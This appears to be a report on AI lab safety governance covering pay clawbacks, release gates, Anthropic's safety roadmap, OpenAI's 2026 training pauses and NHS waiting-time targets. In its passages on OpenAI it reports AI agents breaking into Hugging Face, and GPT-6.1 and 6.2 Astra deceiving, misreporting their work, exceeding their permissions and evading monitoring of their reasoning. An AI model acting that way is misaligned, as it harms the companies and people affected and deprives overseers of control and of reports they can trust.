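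The British triggers are much broader than a correction to the accounts. A bank may reduce or recover pay if there is reasonable evidence that an employee misbehaved or made a material error, or if the bank or the employee's unit suffers a material failure of risk management. A lab could adapt the risk-management trigger almost word for word. Anthropic's clawback is triggered by a financial restatement, which is the case US rules require listed companies to cover. At a minimum, those rules cover only pay that depends on financial results or the share price. Amodei's stock units vest with time, so a clawback might not cover them unless Anthropic's policy goes further than the minimum.

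Deferral worked as intended at Barclays. Jes Staley left as its chief executive in November 2021. Almost two years later, the bank announced that he would lose £17.8 million in bonuses and share awards, after the UK's financial regulator found that he had approved a misleading letter about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The bank could still do this because it hadn't yet paid him most of the money.

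Wells Fargo's board did something similar after the scandal over unauthorized accounts. It cancelled $41 million of chief executive John Stumpf's unvested stock within weeks of the settlement in September 2016, then recovered another $28 million the following April, after an internal investigation. These cases show that boards can take away large sums when a scandal is public and the chief executive has left or is leaving. They provide little evidence about whether the threat of losing pay made anyone more careful beforehand, and it evidently didn't deter Stumpf.

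In October 2025, British regulators decided that the minimum deferral period for senior bankers' bonuses was too long and cut it from seven years to four, partly to make London more competitive. It is hard to tell whether the longer period made British banks safer or the cut made them riskier, because capital requirements and supervision also changed after 2008.

*Executive Compensation and Risk Taking* (Bolton, Mehran and Shapiro, 2015) suggests avoiding the long wait by tying part of a bank executive's pay to the price of insurance against the bank defaulting on its debt. The executives in the paper's model hold stock, so they gain if a gamble succeeds, while the bank's lenders bear much of the loss if it fails. If the bank takes on more risk, the price of this insurance should rise immediately and the executive's pay should fall, even if the gamble eventually works out.

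In 2007, US companies began to disclose their executives' pensions and deferred pay in more detail. Executives may lose this pay if the company goes bankrupt, so it is somewhat like a loan to the company. The paper also reports that the price of insuring a bank's debt tended to fall when the disclosures showed that its chief executive held more of this kind of pay. This means investors expected such executives to take fewer risks, though investors could have been wrong.

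AI companies now have enough debt for a board to try something similar. Anthropic's bonds are rated one notch below investment grade, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. But the price of insuring them would mostly reflect the company's finances. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, The Tech Portal reports. A leader could reduce the default risk more by renegotiating a data center lease than by improving a model's safeguards. Bond prices also don't reflect the risk that worries people most because, as thezvi points out, the stock and the bonds will perform identically if AI kills everyone.

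Bolton, Mehran and Shapiro also warn that shareholders may not want such a contract. When the government insures a bank's depositors, part of the cost of failure falls on taxpayers, so shareholders have less reason to restrain the chief executive. Shareholders of an AI company also have less reason to do so if its worst accidents would mostly hurt people outside the company. This is an argument for regulators to require deferral, as Britain's did, or for directors whom the shareholders didn't elect, like most of Anthropic's, to insist on it.

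### Dismissal and publicity

Dismissing founders takes away their job and much of their influence, but not their shares. At Anthropic, dismissal could earn Dario Amodei money, because his severance terms include an extra year of vesting if the board dismisses him without cause. For his 2025 stock units alone, that year would be worth about $47 million at the offer price, assuming they vest in equal quarterly installments. A board that wants dismissal to be a real threat should agree with the leader in advance which missed targets count as cause.

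Dismissal is also too drastic for most misses, and leaders know it. It makes more sense for dishonesty, such as altering a test result, or for repeatedly missing the same target.

Publishing the result costs almost nothing and can happen within days. Now that Anthropic's shares trade every day, news of a missed target might also cost the founders more than any pay plan would. A 1 percent fall in the share price would cut the value of Amodei's listed stake by about $200 million. However, the price might rise if investors learned that the company had missed a safety target because it was focused on shipping a better model. Publicity works through people who care about safety, such as some employees, customers and officials, and its effect depends on how much trouble they can make for the company.

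### Release gates

A release gate works before harm occurs, which makes it better suited to catastrophic risk than any change a board can make to a leader's pay afterwards. It also gives the leader, and everyone else who wants a model to launch, a reason to help fix its safeguards if the launch can't happen until an outside team has tried and failed to break them.

Delaying a model's release can be expensive. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $184 million a day. If a new model would add 10 percent to that, holding it back for 30 days would cost about $550 million in revenue. The shares listed for Amodei are about 1.4 percent of the company, counting options and unvested stock. If all the lost revenue were profit, his share of the loss would be about $7.5 million, or 27 times the bonus. He would bear that loss even if his pay contract didn't mention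 it. A gate also affects Sam Altman, who has almost no pay for OpenAI's directors to withhold.

Gates are weak because somebody has to announce that one applies. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic was to pause. The policy always had an escape clause, which later became broader. At first, Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

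On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause. It argued mainly that if it stopped while less careful companies carried on, they would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Anthropic's other argument, which matters more for designing targets, is that the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because reaching one would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. For example, a pause might cost a lab $1 billion, while hiding the result would cost it $500 million if anyone found out, with a 20 percent chance of that happening. Hiding the result would then cost $100 million on average, so a company that only cares about money would hide it. If declaring the result instead cost $80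 million in extra monitoring and a short delay, the company would declare it.

This argument is sound, but a company can respond to it in two ways. It can make the consequence milder, as Anthropic did, or keep the consequence and let someone else decide whether the model has reached the threshold. An outside evaluator who wouldn't bear the losses from a pause has much less reason to overlook a crossed threshold. Anthropic said in February that there were no well-established organizations to do broad outside reviews. That excuse is weaker now that METR has six people in Anthropic's offices.

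In place of the pledge, Anthropic committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months and a list of safety goals, which it describes as "no hard commitments". Anthropic can conclude in a Risk Report that the danger is unacceptably high and still justify releasing the model. Williams and Freund worry that such a report wouldn't provoke the reaction that breaking a promise to pause would have. The change upset them less than it might have, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. They suggest that Anthropic could make smaller, unconditional promises, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for any release above a certain level of capability. Both are easy to check within a year and would be far less of a burden than a pause, so Anthropic would have less reason to avoid them.

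Amodei made a much bigger promise when Anthropic listed its shares. In a message reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he wrote that the company would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. The prospectus is more cautious. thezvi reads it as saying that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and wants the whole industry to slow down together. He may be reading too much into a document that lawyers wrote to protect the company from lawsuits. Either way, Amodei's message gives no threshold or date and names nobody to check, so nobody could prove that Anthropic had broken the promise.

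### OpenAI's pauses

Less than six months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, OpenAI declared a threshold even though it stood to lose by doing so. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber risk.

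OpenAI was already dealing with the Hugging Face break-in, and it held back several pieces of work over the next two months. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the summer from the company's perspective. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives the dates of the September pause, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives its length.

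| What happened | What OpenAI held back | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke into Hugging Face in July | Some training of its latest models, including Astra | Two weeks |
| The break-in, and concern about Astra's capabilities | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| A research model got limited internet access in September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
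| GPT-6.1 Astra fell short in safety tests | The planned October release | OpenAI never released it |

OpenAI said that it had "incurred great cost" in tightening its security, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the break-in alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The lasting costs may be greater. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company now requires a form of monitoring in its most capable training runs that uses roughly 20 percent more computing power. If that slows training in proportion, it adds two weeks, the length of the pause, to every ten weeks of training.

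OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a safety requirement blocking a release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to go beyond what it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and on how it reported its work to users.

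So a lab can impose serious consequences on itself, and Anthropic's argument about incentives doesn't apply to every company at all times. But OpenAI had unusually strong reasons to be careful in August and September. Its agents had just attacked another company, and a US senator was investigating. Astra went on sale in early September, so OpenAI lost less by shelving an update to it than it would have by withholding a first release. Anthropic, which was under less pressure over its own incidents, said that its guardrails made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

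The consequences were also milder than Anthropic had feared. OpenAI stopped for days or weeks, fixed particular problems and restarted. This fits the earlier calculation that a company is more willing to admit to a problem when it expects a limited delay. Companies will probably be more honest at a gate with a clear list of conditions for reopening than at one that threatens an indefinite halt.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's own tests suggest that one of the old problems remains. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model did about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It was also better at evading monitoring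 of its reasoning in some tests.

GPT-6.2 may still be a big improvement on GPT-6.1 in these respects. But Jain's explanation in September gave no pass mark, so outsiders can't tell whether the model met OpenAI's original standard or OpenAI relaxed it. If the company had said that a model must disclose known obstacles in, say, 95 percent of test tasks, anyone with access could have checked. Instead, the decision depended on a leader's judgment, and a different leader with the same test results could have released GPT-6.1 without missing any published target.

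OpenAI can also change its rules. It was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August while the largest training run was still on hold. An earlier update lets it adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protection, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*. Both leading labs have thus had rules they could relax if a competitor was less careful. A board that wants stricter rules could at least require that any use of such a clause go to the directors first, with the competitor's name and the evidence.

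### When the prize is too large

A leader will weigh all these penalties against what they hope to win. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that some well-meant schemes make the prize larger. It criticizes the Windfall Clause, a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues under which AI companies promise to donate much of their profits to benefit humanity if those profits become enormous.

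The proposal was partly meant to reduce racing by making it less profitable to win. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* objects that the chief executive would probably decide where the donations go. In an example from the discussion, a founder who owns 10 percent of a company would normally get 10 percent of its profits. If the company gives half its profits away, the founder gets 5 percent but directs another 50 percent to causes of their choice. Someone with strong political or moral aims may well prefer that. Losing also becomes worse, because the winner will spend a fortune on causes the loser might hate, and the loser's investments will earn less from the winner's success.

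One reader pointed out that the original proposal would pay the money into a trust that the company doesn't control. The post's author answered that no company seemed to have set up a legally binding trust like this, and that management would have a lot of influence over its design. Another reader asked whether board oversight would help. The author thought it would stop a chief executive from spending the money on yachts, but not from choosing among respectable causes, and that technology founders' boards are often weak. The author accepted that letting shareholders distribute the money in proportion to their holdings would reduce the chief executive's reason to race, though it would make the clause less distinctive. The author would prefer to name the beneficiaries in advance, ideally the same ones at every company.

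The objection applies only partly to Anthropic's founders. They are giving away their own shares, not profits that would otherwise go to other investors, so their pledge doesn't enlarge the prize. The pledge may not reduce the prize much either, since they can still expect to direct about $120 billion of donations. They would have less reason to want a high share price if they had already put the shares into a trust run by other people. But the board would then find it harder to claw back the shares, because it is much harder to recover stock from a charity than from a chief executive.

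Owning part of a competitor reduces the incentive to race more directly. Amazon and Google each hold Anthropic stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal, so Google makes money if Anthropic's models beat its own. For this reason, the forum post lists investors in all the leading AI companies as possible beneficiaries of a windfall, but it says the arrangement would probably violate antitrust law. A board can take the more modest step of paying part of new stock awards in a broad index fund. The leader would then gain a little less from winning by a few weeks, so the board could put less pay at risk and still deter an early release.

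## How AI labs have kept their own dated safety goals

Anthropic keeps the fullest public record of how a lab has done against its own dated safety goals. In February 2026, the month it dropped its pledge to pause, it published a list of such goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. By late November, six had come due and Anthropic had finished a seventh early. By its own account, it achieved six of these seven. It retired the other, which was its only goal about alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

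### A public promise as a "forcing function"

Anthropic wants the Roadmap to act as a "forcing function", something that makes people do work they would otherwise put off. Many of the goals require departments with different managers to cooperate, and Anthropic (2026) hopes that stating the goals in public will help them do so. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) acknowledges more frankly that safety work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". A chief executive who expects this pressure can publish a goal in advance, which makes giving in more embarrassing.

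Embarrassment is nearly the only penalty for missing a goal, though. Anthropic grades itself and can change the goals at any time, although it says it will try not to make them less ambitious simply because it can't meet them. It also has to discuss changed and missed goals in its Risk Reports. But the policy doesn't require Anthropic to cut anyone's pay or hold back a model over a missed goal.

The public version of the Roadmap leaves out trade secrets and details that might help attackers. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust get the full version. This access is probably the best protection against Anthropic grading itself generously, because the engineers who did the work can compare the full goal with the published result.

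Outsiders have no regular part in the grading, because the yearly outside review covers only procedure. The Trust could change this without a new rule, because it can request an outside review of any section of a Risk Report, and each report has to cover missed goals. METR has already reviewed several Risk Reports, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), so it would be an obvious choice of reviewer.

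### What happened to each goal

The table combines the Roadmap's open goals with Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of goals the company has completed, changed or retired. Anthropic judged every case itself, so the last column also gives what outsiders can see.

| Goal | First date | Later changes | Result | Judge, and public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | None | Finished 29 March | Anthropic; the report is internal |
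| Set a follow-up goal on data retention, or announce that there won't be one | 11 May 2026 | None | Dropped: on 5 May Anthropic announced that it would set none | Anthropic; public announcement |
| Begin one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | None | Two under way by 2 April | Anthropic; short descriptions |
| Security research: plan an extremely secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved" | Anthropic; one paragraph |
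| Security research: build a prototype that verifies which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Renamed in October | Achieved | Anthropic; one paragraph |
| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | None | Achieved with a framework dated June | Anthropic; the framework is public |
| Alignment: uphold Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Reworded 10 July | Retired 19 October, partly unmet, with no dated successor | Anthropic; system cards and Risk Reports |
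| Red-teaming: find jailbreaks as well as outside participants do | 1 January 2027 | None | Finished 6 October 2026; matched or beat the best human in all 24 comparisons, winning 23 | Anthropic; summary of results |
| Automate investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | None | Open | None yet |
| Move toward monitoring all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | None | Open | None yet |
| Improve security across the company | 1 July 2027 | Two areas added 19 October | Open | None yet |
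| Propose a policy on embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | None | Open | None yet |
| Propose a policy on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | None | Open | None yet |

In June, Anthropic's online Roadmap (2026) contained seven dated goals. The November version has five. Of the Roadmap's four areas, security, safeguards and policy each have at least one dated goal, and alignment has none. Anthropic made no further changes between 19 October and 24 November.

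The red-teaming goal produced the most convincing result. Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic runs a bug bounty that rewards outsiders who find jailbreaks, and in February it set out to build a method that finds them at least as well as all those outsiders combined. It built an automated system and compared the system's attacks with the best human submissions on eight questions about biological weapons, for each of three generations of the classifiers that guard its models. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It needed a day or two, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

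Luck is an unlikely explanation. The 24 comparisons aren't independent, because an attack that beats one generation of classifiers may well beat the next. But even counting only the eight questions as separate trials, a system no better than the humans would outperform them on all eight about once in 256 tries.

A better objection is that the comparison leaves out breadth. A crowd is useful partly because it finds many different jailbreaks, but Anthropic's figures compare the system only with the best submission on each question. Anthropic also judged the system's findings to be better in aggregate, which was the test it had set. Its summary omits the number of distinct attacks and how it scored them, though it plans to publish more.

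Anthropic had much more room to grade itself generously on its security research. One project was to explore how its researchers could work under extreme security, with computers cut off from outside networks and comparable physical protection. An inventory of what this would require, with a first estimate of costs and timelines, was due on 15 May. On 5 May Anthropic moved the date to 30 September to put the resources into company-wide security improvements instead. It added that early discussions had made it doubt whether isolated networks were feasible within a year or two.

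In October Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the goal. It had made the inventory and gone further by building prototype environments, but had given little attention to physical security. Anthropic met the goal if the goal was only the inventory, and perhaps half met it if the goal was the whole project. It did at least announce the delay before the deadline and explain it. Anyone checking the date would have needed the update log, because the text of the goal also mistakenly listed 15 September until 29 July.

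The other security project aimed to prove which model had produced a given answer, so that Anthropic would notice if an attacker had tampered with the model. Its engineers built a working prototype, and the signing system they introduced has already caught one harmless glitch. Anthropic now calls the aim "inference verification" instead of "provable inference" because it thinks the old name suggested too narrow an approach, though the new name also suggests a slightly lower bar.

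On data retention, Anthropic met the literal terms of its goal. It promises many customers that it won't store their data, which protects their secrets but makes misuse harder to detect. Its February goal was to set new Roadmap goals based on an internal report about this, but the detailed wording also allowed it to announce that it wouldn't set any, and it did so. It said that a major project was under way and that other internal processes would keep it moving. That may well be true, but without new goals, outsiders had no date they could check.

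Policy goals are the easiest to meet, since the company only has to publish something. Anthropic met its July goal by publishing a framework of proposed rules, mainly for the US federal government (Anthropic, 2026). The January goal is almost impossible to miss, because Anthropic can meet it by either publishing a proposal on the pace of AI development or explaining why it hasn't.

Anthropic already has material for both open policy goals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would require embedded evaluators and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. For the December goal, Anthropic also has to explain how to fund evaluators and protect their independence.

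### Why Anthropic retired its alignment goal

Anthropic's alignment goal, due on 1 October, had four main parts. The company would keep an up-to-date public text of Claude's Constitution, which describes how it wants its models to behave. It would check a sample of its training data for conflicts with the Constitution. It would assess new models' behavior, partly by studying what happens inside them (interpretability). It would also thoroughly test its own arguments that its models were aligned, probably by checking whether its methods could detect models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave.

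Anthropic reported on 19 October that it had kept the text current and included interpretability evidence in all its recent system cards. It had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it intended, and it had run the data check but then stopped doing so routinely. The shortfall in testing was surprising because in February Anthropic had only moderate confidence about the interpretability work and high confidence about the rest of the assessments, although it noted then that its testing of the arguments had been limited so far.

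A skeptic might say that labs keep only the goals that are easy to check. The alignment goal fits this theory, since people can always disagree about whether testing was "thorough". The part that Anthropic kept also fits, because it has a numerical deadline. The company still plans to update the public Constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version.

Even this rule is weaker than it was in February, when the 90 days began with the internal update. Anthropic called the change a clarification. If Anthropic revised the text in January and deployed a model trained on it in June, the public would see the new text by April under the February wording, but by September under the current wording.

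The rest of the Roadmap fits the skeptic's theory less well. Anthropic declared its vague security research goal a success instead of dropping it. It also did not set a follow-up goal on data retention, which it could have made as easy to check as it liked. Two other vague goals, on monitoring and company-wide security, remain in the Roadmap, although neither has come due. Vague goals seem to be easier to declare met as well as easier to drop.

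Anthropic says it stopped the data check because the check found nothing its existing reviews weren't already catching. It says a recent re-run again flagged nothing. This is a good reason to stop a check. A board that insisted on continuing it because it was in the target would waste researchers' time, which is what critics of targets worry about.

How good a reason this is depends on how much data Anthropic sampled, and Anthropic hasn't published that amount. If one training example in 10,000 contains a serious problem, a reviewer who looks at 1,000 examples will miss it about 90 percent of the time. Anthropic also designed the check to find conflicts that Claude could detect, so the check may have missed whatever Claude tends to miss.

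The explanation doesn't cover the unfinished testing of alignment arguments. If usefulness had been the only consideration, Anthropic could have dropped the data check and given the testing a later deadline, as it did with the security research. Instead it retired the whole goal while it considers which goals work best for alignment. That looks more like difficulty in writing a good alignment target than an attempt to hide a failure, since the company volunteered that it had fallen short. But we would also expect this if hard-to-measure work lost its deadlines first.

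The Roadmap no longer has a dated goal for regular alignment audits, but it still includes them among the things Anthropic expects to have in place when AI can automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic thinks AI could reach that point as soon as early 2027.

### How much credit the Roadmap deserves

This evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, which graded itself, and nobody knows what it would have done without the list. It had good reasons to automate red-teaming anyway, since the automated system is much faster than a bounty. It may also have chosen goals it was likely to meet. It was "highly confident" about both goals due on 1 April, and its six successes out of seven are close to the eight or nine out of ten that managers in Merchant and Manzoni's study typically expected.

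In November, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January. This was its largest safety decision of the autumn, and it wasn't in the Roadmap. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

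This suggests that Anthropic's leaders will do some expensive safety work without a dated target. It will also make the Roadmap harder to evaluate, because the extra staff are joining work on security, monitoring and safeguards, the areas where the next big goals are due. If Anthropic meets those goals, the delay may have contributed more than the deadlines did.

Williams and Freund assessed the Roadmap on the blog of the research organization GovAI soon after it appeared, and were fairly positive. They thought concrete near-term goals would make it easier to judge how realistic the company's plans were and how much progress it was making, and they hoped other companies would publish roadmaps too.

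Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is more critical. It treats the new policy as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so its value depends on whether people trust the company. Mowshowitz found some good details in the Roadmap but thought most of it was very high-level. He also argued that the measures Anthropic planned for the arrival of automated AI research didn't address the main danger, that models might improve very quickly and escape control. A company could therefore meet all of these goals on time and still be unprepared for that danger.

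The record since then supports both assessments. Outsiders can follow what happened to each goal in some detail, and nothing obliged Anthropic to finish the alignment work. Mowshowitz has since admitted, in his *Anthropic Risk Report*, that he was wrong to be skeptical of the Risk Reports, because Anthropic revealed alarming things it could have kept to itself. This matters for the Roadmap because missed goals belong in those reports.

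### Promises made in Seoul and at the White House

Other labs' safety promises have mostly been less detailed. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy before the next summit in February 2025, and four more joined later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted 12 companies that had published one, which would leave eight of the 20 without.

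The promise included little detail on how demanding a framework had to be. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the companies had room to improve even if nuclear power is an unfair standard for such a young industry.

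These scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they did. Much of the language was too vague for anyone to check whether a company had kept its word. Companies tended to promise to "develop" protections without specifying them, and used phrases like "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development. Some frameworks also became weaker over time. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell weakening from sensible revision. Anthropic's Roadmap has such a log, which is why outsiders can criticize its changes in such detail.

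xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, met the Seoul deadline with a draft. The draft, published on 10 February 2025, applied only to future models, and xAI promised a revised version within three months. That gave it a second deadline of 10 May, which it missed, as a watchdog group called The Midas Project pointed out at the time. xAI published the finished framework on 20 August, more than three months late. In the meantime it had released a major new model, Grok 4. It suffered some bad press over the missed date but no other obvious consequence.

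Reports on individual models have also arrived late or not at all. In March 2025, Google made an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public and labeled it experimental. It published the model card, a short report on the model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and its model card in August. The deadline for these reports normally depends on the release, so a company can ease it by deciding what counts as a release or a frontier model. A board that wants reports on time has to define both terms itself.

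Beginning in July 2023, companies made another set of promises to the White House, mostly without dates. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring guide and applied it to what 16 companies had publicly disclosed. The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent. The companies averaged only 17 percent on protecting their model weights, the files an attacker would need to copy a model, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

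A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence they could credit, so a company that scored zero may still have good security that it prefers not to describe. The result is better evidence of how hard the promise was to check than of how many weights are at risk. The study also can't show whether deadlines would have helped, because it has no comparable group of promises that had them.

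### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI has publicly tracked at least one dated goal of its own, though for capability rather than safety. In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. He acknowledged that OpenAI might fail to meet these goals. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first.

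"Intern" is at least as vague as anything in Anthropic's Roadmap. OpenAI defines it as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that a person had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Real interns need help too, so the claim isn't absurd. But OpenAI, like Anthropic, judged its own work, and a stricter judge could have failed the system on the same evidence.

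OpenAI had much stronger reasons to pursue this goal than most safety goals, because a system that speeds up research helps it build better models and appeals to investors. OpenAI also set a number and a time limit when it promised 20 percent of its computing power to safety research, but it dissolved the team meant to use that computing power after ten months. The incentives would lead one to expect companies to take capability deadlines more seriously than safety deadlines, but two cases can't establish that they do.

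### Which goals companies kept

Companies didn't always keep goals that had dates, such as xAI's revised framework and Anthropic's alignment goal. Making the result easy to verify didn't help much either, since anyone could see on 11 May 2025 that xAI hadn't published its framework. Anthropic met a similar deadline for its policy framework, so success may have depended more on how much the company cared about the goal than on how it worded it.

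The size of the job seems to have mattered more. Apart from the red-teaming system and the verification prototype, the goals Anthropic met on time were ones that a few people could probably finish without much help from the rest of the company. They included writing a report, choosing some projects and publishing a policy document. The work that was late or fell short was more open-ended and had to compete with other safety and security work, as the delayed plan for a secure research environment did. Many of the goals that companies met were also useful to them in other ways, including the automated red-teaming and OpenAI's research intern.

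A precise test made a result easier for outsiders to believe, whether or not it helped the company achieve it. A score of 23 wins and a tie is more convincing than a statement that a goal was "broadly achieved". None of these goals had a known financial penalty or a rule blocking a release until the goal was met, so the record provides no evidence about whether such consequences would have helped companies meet their deadlines.

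The goals that most need a forcing function haven't come due yet. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to be "moving toward" keeping central records of all its critical AI development and having AI search them for signs of sabotage or theft, by people or by models. Building this system will take cooperation from much of the company, and some researchers may dislike having their work watched. But almost any progress would satisfy the goal as worded. METR's staff at Anthropic could apply a stricter test by listing the systems that matter and counting how many feed the central records.

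## What happened when managers in other industries were given safety targets

English hospitals provide much better evidence than AI labs do of how managers respond to targets that carry serious penalties. From 2000, hospital managers had to meet targets for patient waiting times by set dates, and some who failed lost their jobs.

### Waiting times in England and Scotland

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) treats patients free of charge and rations planned operations by making people wait. In the early 1990s, some waited more than two years. In 2000 the government announced a maximum wait for England that would fall in steps, from 18 months in March 2001 to six months in 2005. It published each hospital's waiting times and combined them with other measures into a yearly rating of zero to three stars. Under this system, which critics called "targets and terror", managers with good results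 gained more freedom from central control and those with bad results risked being fired.

Scotland had the same kind of health service, but its new government kept an older guarantee that nobody would wait more than 12 months, published no figures for individual hospitals and didn't punish managers for long waits. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, used this difference as a natural experiment. They measured the share of people on the waiting list who had waited more than six, nine and 12 months in each quarter from 1997 to early 2004. They then subtracted the change in Scotland from the change in England to remove the effect of anything that changed waits equally in both countries.

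| Patients who had waited | Extra fall in England, in percentage points | Size relative to the 1997 level | Extra fall after allowing for staff numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 6 months | 6.1 | About 20% | 3.7 |
| Over 9 months | 4.1 | About 35% | 2.0 |
| Over 12 months | 2.6 | About 60% | 1.7 |

The longest waits fell by the largest proportion, as one would expect if the targets were responsible. Waits of over six months also became less common, even though six months didn't become the limit until after the study's data ended. So hospitals don't seem to have met the targets simply by making everyone else wait longer. Before 2000, waits in the two countries had moved roughly in parallel, which makes it less likely that England was already improving for some other reason.

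There is some evidence that health budgets grew faster in England than in Scotland, so the table's last column adjusts for staffing. That adjustment may understate the effect of the targets, since hiring people is one way to meet them. Even after it, the effect is probably too large to be due to luck.

Scotland's figures also show how a definition can hide a problem. The published statistics left out patients who had postponed treatment and those whom doctors considered a low priority. These patients made up 28 percent of everyone waiting in December 2002. The published figures showed almost nobody in Scotland waiting more than a year, but with these patients included, about 12 percent waited that long, on average over the whole period. Scotland appeared to meet its 12-month guarantee but would have missed it under English rules.

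Propper and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of the deadlines, the threat of dismissal and the published results, because England introduced all of them together. Some evidence comes from ambulance services, which from 1996 were supposed to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes (Bevan and Hood, 2006, *What's measured is what matters*). Four years later, some services still managed only 40 percent. In 2002 the target began to count heavily toward their star ratings, and by the end of that year even the worst service reported nearly 70 percent. The deadline and the measure hadn't changed, so the improvement probably came from the new consequences, though part of the reported improvement was false.

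### The four-hour emergency target

Another target, which took effect in 2004, required hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 98 percent of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the figure to 95 percent in 2010. By 2011, a hospital that missed the target in any week paid a fine of about $300 for each patient who had waited too long, more than twice what it earned from an average emergency patient. Doctors complained that managers cared more about the time limit than about the patients.

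*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) studied 24.7 million emergency visits between April 2011 and March 2013. The researchers couldn't compare hospitals with and without the four-hour target, because it applied to every hospital in England at once, and they couldn't compare waits before and after it, because good earlier records don't exist. Instead, they used the distribution of waiting times, which is smooth except around four hours, where a huge number of patients leave just before the deadline. They fitted a smooth curve to the waits far from the deadline to estimate how long patients would have waited without the target.

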